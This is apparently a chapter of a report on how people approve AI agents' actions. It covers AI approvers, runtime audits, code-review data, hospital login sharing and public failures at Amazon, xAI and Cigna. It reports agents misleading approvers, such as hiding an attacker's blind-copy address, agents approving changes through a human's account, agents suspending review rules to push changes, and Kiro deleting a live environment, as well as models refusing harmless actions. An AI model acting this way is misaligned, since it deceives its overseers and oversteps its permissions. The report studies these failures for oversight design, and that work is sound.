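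Choosing an AI reviewer from another company only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

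In the most direct test of models as approvers, from October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 current models from 9 vendors to judge 23 malicious actions and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. Each model saw every action in different forms, including the requesting agent's own description alone and a card that trusted software had built from the action itself.

| What the approver saw | Attacks caught | Harmless actions refused |
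|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| A card built from the action | 98% | 16% |

One attack shows where the difference comes from. A user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent did so, but it also blind-copied an attacker's address and left that out of its description. All 15 models approved the description, and one remarked that the action matched the request exactly, but they all refused the card, which listed both recipients.

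Adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them can see the evidence of an attack. Fifteen approvals of the agent's description would have looked like overwhelming support in a log, but they were worth no more than one. In the joint-miss formula, the correlation on that attack was 1. The same would hold for fifteen people. The exceptions fit this explanation. From the description alone, the models caught nearly all the attacks that used lookalike web addresses, and in those cases the agent's text repeated the suspicious address.

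Kodathala and colleagues also found that showing the card without the agent's explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. They cite an earlier study in which an agent's justifications made AI monitors more willing to approve forbidden actions, so the facts on the card seem to have removed most of that influence.

The models refused 16% of harmless actions, partly because of how the test was designed. The researchers had filled message bodies with obvious stand-in text to avoid using real content, and the models objected to sending a "placeholder" instead of a report. Of 103 refusals of harmless actions, 88 gave this reason. Without those 88, the refusal rate would have been about 2%. The models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned the stand-in text counted as a miss, so the text can't explain their success against attacks.

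The test had no human subjects, so the 98% is not an estimate of how often Ruth would notice a bad proposal. The models also only had to spot a mismatch between what the user asked for and what the agent was about to do, so the test didn't cover mistakes in the request itself.

### A filter, but not an accountable person

A model can still be very useful for screening proposals before they reach the human approver. The more than 6,000 model decisions in the October test cost under $9 in total, so a plant could afford to have a model read every proposal. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is malicious, and a model catches 98% of those and refuses 2% of the rest. Out of a thousand proposals, it will refuse about 21, and 20 of those will be harmless. That is far too many wrong refusals for the model to make the final decision, but it's a good way to choose which proposals a person should examine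 closely.

A language model can't replace the person whose name goes in the log. Microsoft's design for binding approvals to actions, which Kodathala and colleagues tested, doesn't let a language model's output count as a human approval stage. An investigator can ask Ruth what she knew about the water that night, compare her answer with the records and find out whether anyone pressured her. She can lose her authority to approve doses if she was reckless, whereas a model has nothing to lose. A model can generate an explanation on request, but this isn't testimony about what happened, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone asks.

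A person chose the model, wrote its instructions and set the level of risk at which it may approve changes. If the plant lets a model approve small dose changes by itself, the honest entry names the person who made that decision: "approved automatically under the policy that R. Adler signed on 3 June", with the model's version beside it. Listing the model as second approver would wrongly suggest that a second accountable person had judged the change.

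The filter also creates a new way to prime people. If Ruth's screen shows "automated review: no problems found" above the proposal, she is like the second inspector who can see the first one's results, or the guard comparing two faces under the word "match". The model's reliability makes this worse, because second inspectors slackened when the first inspector was highly reliable. For large changes, the plant should hide the model's verdict until she has recorded her own.

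### Where the second check is worth the time

Assigning a second approver to every proposal is a poor use of people. Suppose approvers at the plant did as well as the nurses in the 2026 trial, so that a second check caught an extra 11.4% of errors, and each check took five minutes. The time needed to catch one more error would then depend almost entirely on how common errors are.

| Proposals that are wrong | Extra errors caught per 1,000 proposals | Staff time per extra error caught |
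|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.6 | 146 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 5.7 | 15 hours |

So it makes sense to save the second check for proposals that are unusually likely to be wrong, or unusually harmful if they are. At the plant, these might be cuts of more than a quarter, anything the automated filter has flagged, and anything Ruth feels unsure about. The Sydney nurses' optional checks support including the last group, and asking for a second opinion should not count against her.

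For those few proposals, the second approver should have a source of information that Ruth didn't use, such as a hand sample, and a short list of what to compare. He should commit to a dose before he sees hers. Both should expect to hear how they did individually, because only that expectation kept the Berlin participants checking when they thought they had a partner. Since real errors are rare, the plant would have to insert some in drills to have anything to report.

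In the 2026 trial, double checking brought no benefit to nurses with less than five years' experience. Koyama and colleagues add that junior nurses may not correct a senior colleague's error, which happened in one of the simulations they reviewed. This matters for plants on night shifts, when the obvious second approver is whichever trainee is on duty. If the only other person on site is a trainee who wouldn't contradict Ruth, it would be safer to hold the last safe dose and phone another supervisor.

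## Audits, logs and surveys of deployed systems

Researchers running a simulation know who made each decision because they watched it happen, but an investigator at a working company has only what the software recorded and what people remember. Ruth Adler could check every chlorine dose carefully and still leave a record that looks the same as a careless reviewer's.

### What agent software stores

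Many AI agents run inside a *runtime*, a software library that passes the model's requests to other programs and can pause for a person's approval. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at this stage. In October 2026, they published their own approval protocol and an audit testing what such a pause guarantees in ten runtimes.

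They wrote a small test program for each runtime and replaced the AI model with a scripted stand-in, so that the results depended only on the runtime. They ran the tests on nine runtimes. The tenth needs a live model, so they read its released code instead. Some properties didn't apply to every runtime, and two runtimes had two ways of asking a person for approval, so the table counts approval mechanisms rather than products.

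| Property | Mechanisms measured | Held | Held in part | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approval covers only the exact action approved | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The approval works only once | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| The runtime limits how many requests an agent can raise | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

For the four mechanisms that failed the first test, an approval isn't reliable evidence that the person approved the action that ran. The missing limit on requests is a separate problem, because an agent that asks too often can wear its approver down, and an approval given out of fatigue leaves the same entry as a considered one.

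Kodathala and colleagues report that none of the runtimes produces an approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned flag in the run's saved state, so an outsider can't tell who set it. The researchers left this finding out of their counts because it comes from reading the programming interfaces, not from a test.

AWS advises companies to log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, reasons and time. A company that builds on one of these runtimes would generally have to add a trustworthy version of that log itself, and some surely do. The audit covers the approval step that each runtime documents, not the systems that companies have built around it, so it only partly supports Schrock's claim that a typical approval is a click recorded in a database that the approval system's operator controls and can change.

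The audit also leaves out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for these three proprietary coding agents but didn't run the tests. The audit's results apply only to the versions tested. One runtime, Agno, failed the single-use test in two releases and partly passed it in a later one.

### Who reviews an agent's code

GitHub's public records show what happens after an agent proposes a change, and they cover more changes than any audit could. *AIDev* (2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from coding agents. Most of the detailed studies use the 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity).

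The author field in these records often names the wrong party. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, while the dataset's other three agents (Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) submit their work under the account of the developer who started them. Based on the counts for each agent in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026), about 71% of the 33,596 pull requests came from agents that use a developer's account.

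In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 16% of these pull requests had a recorded review by at least one human. AI agents were the only reviewers on another 23%, and the remaining 61% had no recorded review.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that a person had reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. About 26% of the human reviewers' comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% of their comments on human work.

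An empty review field also doesn't mean that nobody read the code. A developer may read an agent's code on her own computer before the pull request exists, or read it on GitHub and merge it without submitting a review. Yoshioka and colleagues found that the submitter's own account merged 78% of the agents' merged pull requests, compared with 58% of the human ones. When an agent uses a developer's account, the person who asked for the change therefore probably usually merged it too.

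Agents seem to merge few pull requests under their own names. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) identified an agent as the approver in 54 merged pull requests, or 0.24%, and a person had already completed a review in 33 of those. The paper treats this figure as an upper limit on how often agents decide independently, because ordinary automation can leave the same log entry. But an agent that merges through a person's account would probably be recorded as a person, so the true figure could be higher.

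### Is the requester a second pair of eyes?

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected more than 2.5 million pull requests from projects that use coding agents. They sorted the merged ones by which people took part in the review, then averaged the shares across projects.

| People in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
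|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agents' pull requests that had an independent human reviewer depends on how we count the developer who invoked the agent. It is 65.5% if she counts as an independent reviewer, compared with 48% for human pull requests. It drops to 25.4% if she counts as a proposer, as she does under the formal rule for separation of duties and GitHub's own approval rule. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The 25.4% figure is the relevant one for whether someone other than the proposer approved the change, but even it is generous, because it includes people who took part in the discussion without necessarily approving.

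The share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for humans' pull requests. The 34.5% in the table is higher because it covers the whole period and gives small projects the same weight as large ones. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026 for agents, and from about five hours to eight for humans.

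The older figures in particular may not describe current practice. AIDev's reviews come from the first seven months of 2025, when many teams were trying these tools for the first time. Public projects may also differ from companies, where contracts and auditors often require a second approval.

### Agents behind a person's account

GitHub's logs can't show whether a person or an agent was using an account, but transcripts of the agents' sessions sometimes can. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) compared the logs with the transcripts at his company, Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. He leads its three-person engineering team and was preparing for SOC 2, an outside audit of a company's security controls.

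From 3 October 2026, GitHub allowed a change into the company's main code only if it had passed the required tests and an account other than the author's had approved it. By 16 October, 263 changes had gone in, excluding routine updates by a bot. Manji rechecked both conditions against the raw records and found that all 263 met them. But 71 of the changes (27%) had no approval other than one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of these, the change itself also carried markers of an agent's work. On GitHub, each appears as a developer's change that the technical lead approved.

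Manji made some of the approval decisions on his account himself and had an agent submit them. He left others to the agent and kept no record of which were which. Nobody, including Manji, can now establish who made the decision in each of the 71 cases, so they don't show that a human decision was missing in all 71.

The other 192 changes aren't a clean comparison, because Manji didn't have the transcripts of the engineers who approved them. One engineer told him that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked the findings and made the decision.

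GitHub's records were much better at linking an approval to an exact version of the code. In the last weeks of the study, 84 of 332 pull requests, about a quarter, changed after somebody had approved them, and GitHub cancelled the outdated approvals. If changes after approval are that common elsewhere, action binding would often be useful even where nobody is trying to cheat. However, it can't capture everything an approver means. An engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody fix a misleading figure, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes before anyone had fixed the figure.

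In the days before the rule became permanent, agents suspended it to push through 17 changes, nearly all under a recorded security emergency. People or agents approved 13 of them afterwards, but the other four were never approved. The agents could suspend the rule because Manji's login had permission to change the protection settings as well as to approve changes.

The study covers one small company, and its author was studying approvals in his own name. It shows that a complete and valid set of approvals can hide who decided, but it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere. Claude Code deletes the transcripts after about 30 days, so an investigator who arrived two months later would normally find only GitHub's record.

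Larger collections of transcripts now exist, such as *AgentLogs* (2026), which has step-by-step records of 635,886 agent sessions from 40,565 public projects, including the prompts. Researchers could use them to check whether a requester's instructions shaped a particular change, which a delegation token can't show. But the records cover only agents on GitHub's own cloud platform, so they would not include an agent running on a developer's laptop under her login.

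### Borrowed logins in hospitals

Hospitals have recorded individual logins for much longer than software teams have used agents. *Healthcare Worker Contact Networks and the Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Infections* describes login records from a large American hospital with more than 17,000 terminals. Each record includes the login's start and end time, the room, a code for the employee, and the employee's job type and department. The researchers used these records to work out which staff had been near each other.

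That is most of the chain an investigator wants, including a role, but it depends on employees using their own logins, and studies of hospital work suggest some don't. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* recounts a study of two small Swedish hospitals in which staff left the patient registration system logged on and everyone used the same session. Staff had also written passwords on notes above their computers and, in one consultation room, on the wall. In interviews for *Challenges of Confidentiality in Clinical Settings*, one participant said care providers mostly used each other's passwords because they forgot their own.

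Reports of login sharing differ depending on whom researchers ask. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most of the hospital staff interviewed denied sharing logins, and the researchers never saw it happen, but five members of the support team said that it did. Neither the denials nor the lack of sightings is strong evidence, because people have a reason to deny breaking a rule and may behave differently when a researcher is in the room. Support staff may overestimate how common sharing is, because they mainly hear about problems.

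A physician in that study described how this might happen. A colleague phones a busy doctor to ask whether a patient may have a certain medicine, and the doctor tells the colleague to just fix it. If the colleague enters the order under the doctor's login, the record names someone who agreed, in a sense, but who didn't enter the order and may not have thought about it for long. Manji's account produced the same kind of record when an agent passed on his decisions.

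We can't estimate from these interviews what share of entries name the wrong person. A hospital could make a better estimate by comparing its logs with independent records, such as door badge records or the duty roster. If Ruth's login were active in the control room while door records showed her badge at the pumping station, at least one record would be wrong. The comparison would not detect a colleague using her login while she sat at the next desk.

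### What organisations say about themselves

Surveys have a similar weakness because they record what an organisation believes about its systems. For example, the 28% that told the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor everywhere were reporting their own belief. A *sponsor* is responsible for the agent but may have had nothing to do with a particular action. Bashi AI could truthfully have answered that every approval traced back to a named employee while being unable to say who decided on 71 changes.

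Survey researchers would get better answers if they picked one agent action from the previous month and asked the organisation to name the person who approved it, with evidence, within a day. Fewer organisations would agree to take part, but the survey would measure what they can document rather than how confident they are.

Asking reviewers whether they know who prepared the work is also useful. Manji asked his two engineers to rate, out of five, how well they knew whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request from that colleague's account. They answered 2 and 3. Two people are too few to generalize from, but both were experienced with agents and worked in a team of three, where it should be unusually easy to know who did what.

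### Signs of an empty approval

An *empty approval* is one that a real, authorised person gave without examining the proposal. Attribution can't detect empty approvals, so organisations look for patterns across many decisions, chiefly how long approvers take, how often they refuse, what they write, and whether they catch planted errors.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracked three of these signs in 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in AIDev. For most measures they split each person's reviews into an early and a late period, but for comments they compared the first tenth with the last tenth.

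| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers most likely grew used to approving and inspected the code less. The same reviewing community didn't become more lenient towards people's pull requests over those months, which counts against a general drop in standards. But the agents were improving during 2025, and Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure the quality of the agents' code. Better code would also produce more approvals, fewer requests for changes and fewer comments, so the comments don't distinguish less careful review from better code as well as the paper suggests.

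That measure can be misleading. Reviews took more than three times as long to arrive, probably because queues were longer. GitHub doesn't record when somebody starts reading, so the figures don't separate waiting from reading. The water plant could get a better measure by timing Ruth from the moment the proposal appears on her phone. An approval two seconds later would show that she hadn't read a long proposal, but an approval after ten minutes wouldn't prove that she had, because she might have been doing something else.

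Fast approvals can also be reasonable. At Bashi AI, some cancelled approvals needed renewing only because a developer had brought the change up to date with the rest of the code. Approving an unchanged proposal again should take about as little effort as one engineer reported, which was "close to zero".

Written comments are no longer harder to fake than a click. On 14 October, one of Manji's engineers approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a review of at least 459 characters. The engineer may have read everything beforehand, or agents may have drafted the text. Measuring the style of comments is not an easy way to tell who wrote them. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports that human comments on specific lines in AIDev have a median length of 11 words, too short for many measures of wording to work well.

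The refusal rate is the easiest sign to calculate and the easiest to misread. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong ones that Ruth refuses, and $f$ the share of sound ones that she refuses. Then

$$\text{refusal rate} = p\,d + (1-p)\,f.$$

The plant can measure only the left-hand side. If she never refuses a sound proposal, so $f = 0$, and her refusal rate is 2%, very different situations could produce that rate.

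| Proposals that are wrong | Wrong ones she refuses | Refusal rate | Wrong doses approved per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 5 |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 180 |

In the first row she is a careful supervisor with a good agent, and in the second she is barely looking at the proposals. A target for refusals would make the number even less useful, because she could meet it by refusing sound proposals at random.

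Refusal rates may leave out the people who approve most readily. AWS says its coding tool Kiro has a supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action, and an autopilot mode, in which the agent proceeds alone. If the most trusting users switch to autopilot, the refusal rate among the remaining users will rise even though nobody has become more careful. A company should therefore report both how often people refuse and how much work bypasses approval.

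Planted errors avoid much of this guesswork, because the plant knows that each one is wrong and can measure $d$ directly. If Ruth refuses 80% of the planted errors and 2% of real proposals, the first row is much closer to the truth than the second. The difficulty is collecting enough of them. Even if she catches all $n$ planted errors, the plant can be 95% confident only that she misses fewer than

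$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

of errors like those. With five planted errors the limit is 45%, with 20 it is 14%, and with 60 it is 5%. At one a week, 60 would take more than a year, by which time her habits or the agent may have changed. Pooling several supervisors' results gives an answer sooner, but it can hide one person who approves everything.

Whoever designs the tests will insert mistakes they can imagine, such as a misplaced decimal point, and a supervisor may become good at spotting only those. She may also learn to recognise a test, or stay more alert than usual because tests are more common than real errors. The plant has to block each test dose at the controller, because a note in the proposal can't guarantee that the dose won't reach the pump if she approves it. The log should mark each test, in a field she can't see until she has answered, so that a later investigator doesn't mistake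 it for a real decision to cut the chlorine.

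## Case reports: what the records showed after failures

Companies rarely publish their approval logs, but after a public failure, official statements, leaked documents and lawsuits reveal some of the contents. An outsider can then ask who proposed the action, who approved it, whether they were different people, what the record proved and what the organisation changed. For the failures at Amazon, xAI and Cigna, several answers are still in dispute.

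### Amazon's December outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers in one region of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had been involved. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make some changes. Kiro then chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

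The newspaper's sources said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. On this account, the agent proposed the deletion, and only someone who had set the agent to work could have approved it.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggested.

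| Point | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An agent with an engineer's permissions deleted a live environment | An engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the use of AI was a coincidence |
| Did Kiro delete the environment? | Yes | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Second person's approval | Normally required, but not in this case | Made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards |
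| A second AWS outage involving AI | Yes, with the tool Amazon Q Developer | No, that event happened elsewhere in Amazon |

TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out the gap in the second row. Amazon later explained the last row, when a spokesperson told GeekWire where the other event had taken place.

Both sides therefore agree that an engineer had too much access, but they disagree about whether to call the result an AI failure. For attribution, it matters more whether Kiro requested authorisation before deleting anything, and neither side has published that. Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but these engineers may have changed the setting. If Kiro made the request, a person approved the deletion, perhaps without understanding what the request meant, whereas if somebody had switched the requests off, nobody approved it.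 A log that recorded only the engineer's role would look the same in both cases, as it does whenever an agent impersonates its user.

Amazon wrote an internal review of the outage, which may well answer the question, but the public has only the competing descriptions. Secondary records add errors. The OECD incident database's entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), has a summary labeled as AI-generated. The entry repeats the disputed claim of two AWS outages and adds that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", which neither side had claimed. The newspaper's sources said the engineers allowed Kiro to make changes, and Amazon said the permissions were too broad.

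It's also unclear whether Amazon's remedy, "peer review for production access", means that a colleague checks each change to a live system or only that a colleague approves an engineer's access. Under the second reading, an engineer could get approval for an afternoon's access, and an agent using that access could delete an environment an hour later without anyone else seeing the proposal.

### Bad advice from an old wiki

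Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In the worst of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices and account details for six hours.

Amazon says that none of the incidents it reviewed involved code written by AI, and that AI tools played a part in only one. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that its systems let the resulting mistake spread further than it should have.

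Here the AI system proposed a change and an engineer made it. A change record naming the engineer would be accurate, but it might not include the AI's advice. Amazon doesn't say whether anybody reviewed the change. A second engineer who relied on the same wiki would probably have missed the mistake too.

Accounts conflict about what Amazon changed afterwards. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. NDTV, citing documents that Business Insider obtained, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

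Amazon's denial and the report of a reset could both be accurate, because a rule that every change to a critical system needs two reviews covers AI-assisted changes without being specific to them. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes, which works only if the company knows which changes AI assisted. An engineer who reads a chatbot's advice and then types the command herself may leave no record of the assistance.

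Roytburg says that the company's briefing document for a meeting about the outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months, and that somebody removed the reference before staff met. The Financial Times had seen both versions. The deletion might have hidden an embarrassing finding or corrected a mistaken one. A version history showing who made the edit and why would help an investigator tell which, so edits to an incident report need to be attributed to named people as much as the approvals it describes.

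### xAI's two unauthorised prompts

People at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, write the standing instructions, or *system prompt*, that its chatbot Grok receives along with each user's question. In February 2025, a user asked Grok to print its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, responded on X that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). He described the employee as someone from OpenAI who hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and said the company had reversed the change at once and Musk had not been involved.

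The company's explanation focused on the employee who proposed the change, and it is less clear who approved it. eWeek reports that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed it. If reviewers looked at the new instruction and let it through, the employee had followed the normal process and shared the mistake with whoever approved it. If the change never reached them, nobody approved it. VentureBeat reports that a former xAI engineer publicly asked whether people could really change the prompt without review.

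"A former OpenAI employee" is an odd public attribution. Colleagues could probably work out who it was, but outsiders learned nothing about the person's job or authority at xAI. The assurance about Musk is hard to check even from inside the company, because an edit log can show that he didn't make the change himself but can't rule out that someone passed on a request from him.

In the second case, three months later, Grok began answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that somebody had made an unauthorised modification to the prompt at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May and had "circumvented" the existing review process. Babuschkin had said in February that the system was working as it should.

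xAI's statement gave the time of the edit but no name or role, and the time is slightly uncertain. California is on daylight time in May, so "3:15 AM PST", taken literally, is 4:15 AM local time. Anyone matching the edit to sign-in or door badge records would need to know which hour xAI meant.

Some news coverage used the phrase "rogue employee", which WSVN traces to a reply that Grok posted under the company's statement. Like any explanation a model generates on request, that reply is not evidence of who edited the prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that somebody deleted many of the offending answers, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

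The company had reasons not to name the employee, who might have faced threats and may have been entitled to confidentiality. It could still have published the employee's role, how the change got past review and whether a second person knew about it, or it could have had an outside auditor confirm those facts. Without either, the public has to trust the company's claim that the change was "unauthorised", which a company would have reason to make whether a lone employee broke the rules or a manager approved something embarrassing.

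xAI promised to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists the measures). It also began publishing its prompts on GitHub. That lets outsiders see what Grok's instructions are, but the text of a prompt doesn't show who approved it.

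A prompt can be properly approved and still be bad. In July 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. The Decoder (2025) later reported that xAI had reversed prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses. Babuschkin answered "Good point" to a call for more openness about controls on Grok other than the prompt.

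### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

At Cigna, an American health insurer, software generated the denials, and a doctor with the required role signed each one. This formally satisfies the rule that the approver must not be the proposer.

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, described Cigna's claim reviews in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that the company considered acceptable for it. When they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject a whole batch without opening any patient's file. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

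Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. The company said the software was simple sorting technology that matched codes, used no AI, and was meant to pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment, but a review could still leave a patient with a bill.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim could also come from a doctor spending a minute on a batch of 50. If all 50 claims are for the same test and the same unsuitable diagnosis, a minute might be enough to confirm that the rule applies, but it isn't enough to find the one patient whose file contains a good reason for the test. Whether the reviews were adequate therefore depends on what the doctor was supposed to decide. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, which suggests that the doctor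 should do more than check that two codes don't match.

The doctors were nominally separate from the software, but a doctor who saw only the software's flag would repeat its mistakes. The doctors also worked for the company that saved money on each denial.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, including one that Cigna had let software make a decision that its health plans reserved for a medical director. A doctor's signature on each denial was therefore not enough to end the case, though the ruling didn't establish that the allegations are true. Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed clinician, not an AI tool alone, to make any decision that care isn't medically necessary.

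Attribution partly worked at Cigna because the company had recorded how many claims its doctors denied and how long they took. Such figures can reveal approvals given without real review. If the log had contained only "denied after medical review", it would have hidden the problem.

### What a handful of failures can establish

These cases became public because something went wrong and somebody noticed. When a review catches a dangerous change, the request is cancelled and journalists don't write about it, so these cases can't show how often approval works.

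The people describing the failures also have interests. Amazon sells Kiro, and xAI had to protect a product it advertised as truth-seeking. Anonymous employees may be acting on a grudge or warning about a danger that managers ignored, and a reader usually can't tell which. The evidence is stronger where both sides agree on something that embarrasses one of them, such as the excessive permissions at AWS.

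None of the cases has a comparison group. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't check this without knowing what share of changes engineers make with them. Suppose AI was involved in one of the four retail incidents in March. If engineers used AI for a quarter of all changes, we would expect one incident in four to involve it even if it made no difference. If they used it for three-quarters, the changes made with AI would look much safer than the rest, and if they used it for a twentieth, those changes would look much more dangerous. With only four incidents, chance could produce any of these patterns.

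The same problem makes the remedies hard to evaluate. AWS introduced peer review after December, but a year without another such outage would be weak evidence that the review worked if outages of that kind were already rare. The cases can still establish that a particular failure is possible. The Cigna case shows that an organisation can have an authorised, separate approver for every decision and still face a serious dispute over whether anyone actually reviewed the decisions.

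### The moral crumple zone

Putting a name on each approval could make it easier to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system she had little control over fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

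One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on the operators' panel showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators misjudged what was happening, and accounts of the accident often blamed them, although the panel's designers had not provided an indicator of whether the valve had actually closed.

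The recent cases fit her claim unevenly.

| Case | Where the public blame went | Control that the blamed party had |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, December | A user's error, according to the company | An engineer chose to use the agent, but may not have known how much access it had |
| Amazon, March | An engineer who followed bad advice, and the systems that let the error spread | The engineer could have checked the advice |
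| xAI, February | The employee who changed the prompt | Direct control over the wording, on the company's account |
| Cigna | Mainly the company | Cigna designed the process and employed the doctors |

The December outage comes closest to a crumple zone. "User error" covers both the engineer who ran Kiro and whoever configured the role, who may have been different people, but Amazon changed its process and didn't name anyone. If xAI's account is right, its employee wasn't in a crumple zone, because that person wrote the instruction. At Cigna, the doctors were the nearest humans and had little information, but the patients sued the insurer.

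The pattern in the table is narrower than Elish's claim. At Amazon and xAI, the company's explanation began with an individual's mistake, while reporters and critics asked about permissions and review. Like most writers of case studies, Elish chose her examples to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often blame is misplaced either. Even if misplaced blame is rare, reviewers who fear it may approve or refuse proposals to protect themselves.

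Leaving names out of the log wouldn't solve this. Ruth Adler's managers at the water plant would still know who was on duty, and she would have no record with which to defend herself. A better answer is to record the conditions in which she decided as well as her name. For the chlorine cut at 03:14, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Authority | Shift supervisor, may change a dose by up to 0.5 mg/L and may refuse any proposal |
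| Time | 40 seconds from display to approval, with 11 other requests waiting |
| Information | One probe reading and the agent's reason; second probe out of service |
| Process | Screen and time limit set by the operations manager, approved by the head of water quality |

An investigator reading this entry would probably question the operations manager before Ruth. If the entry had shown an empty queue, two working probes that disagreed and an approval after three seconds, the investigator would have harder questions for Ruth. The fields can therefore protect a supervisor, but only if she was careful. Because everyone involved has a reason to remember the night differently, software should fill in the fields when she makes her decision.

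The last field is missing from the public record more often than any other. AWS hasn't said who configured the role that gave an engineer too much access, and xAI hasn't said who designed a review process that one person could get around. Time limits, batch sizes and agent permissions shape every later approval, so each of these settings also needs a named proposer and a separate approver.
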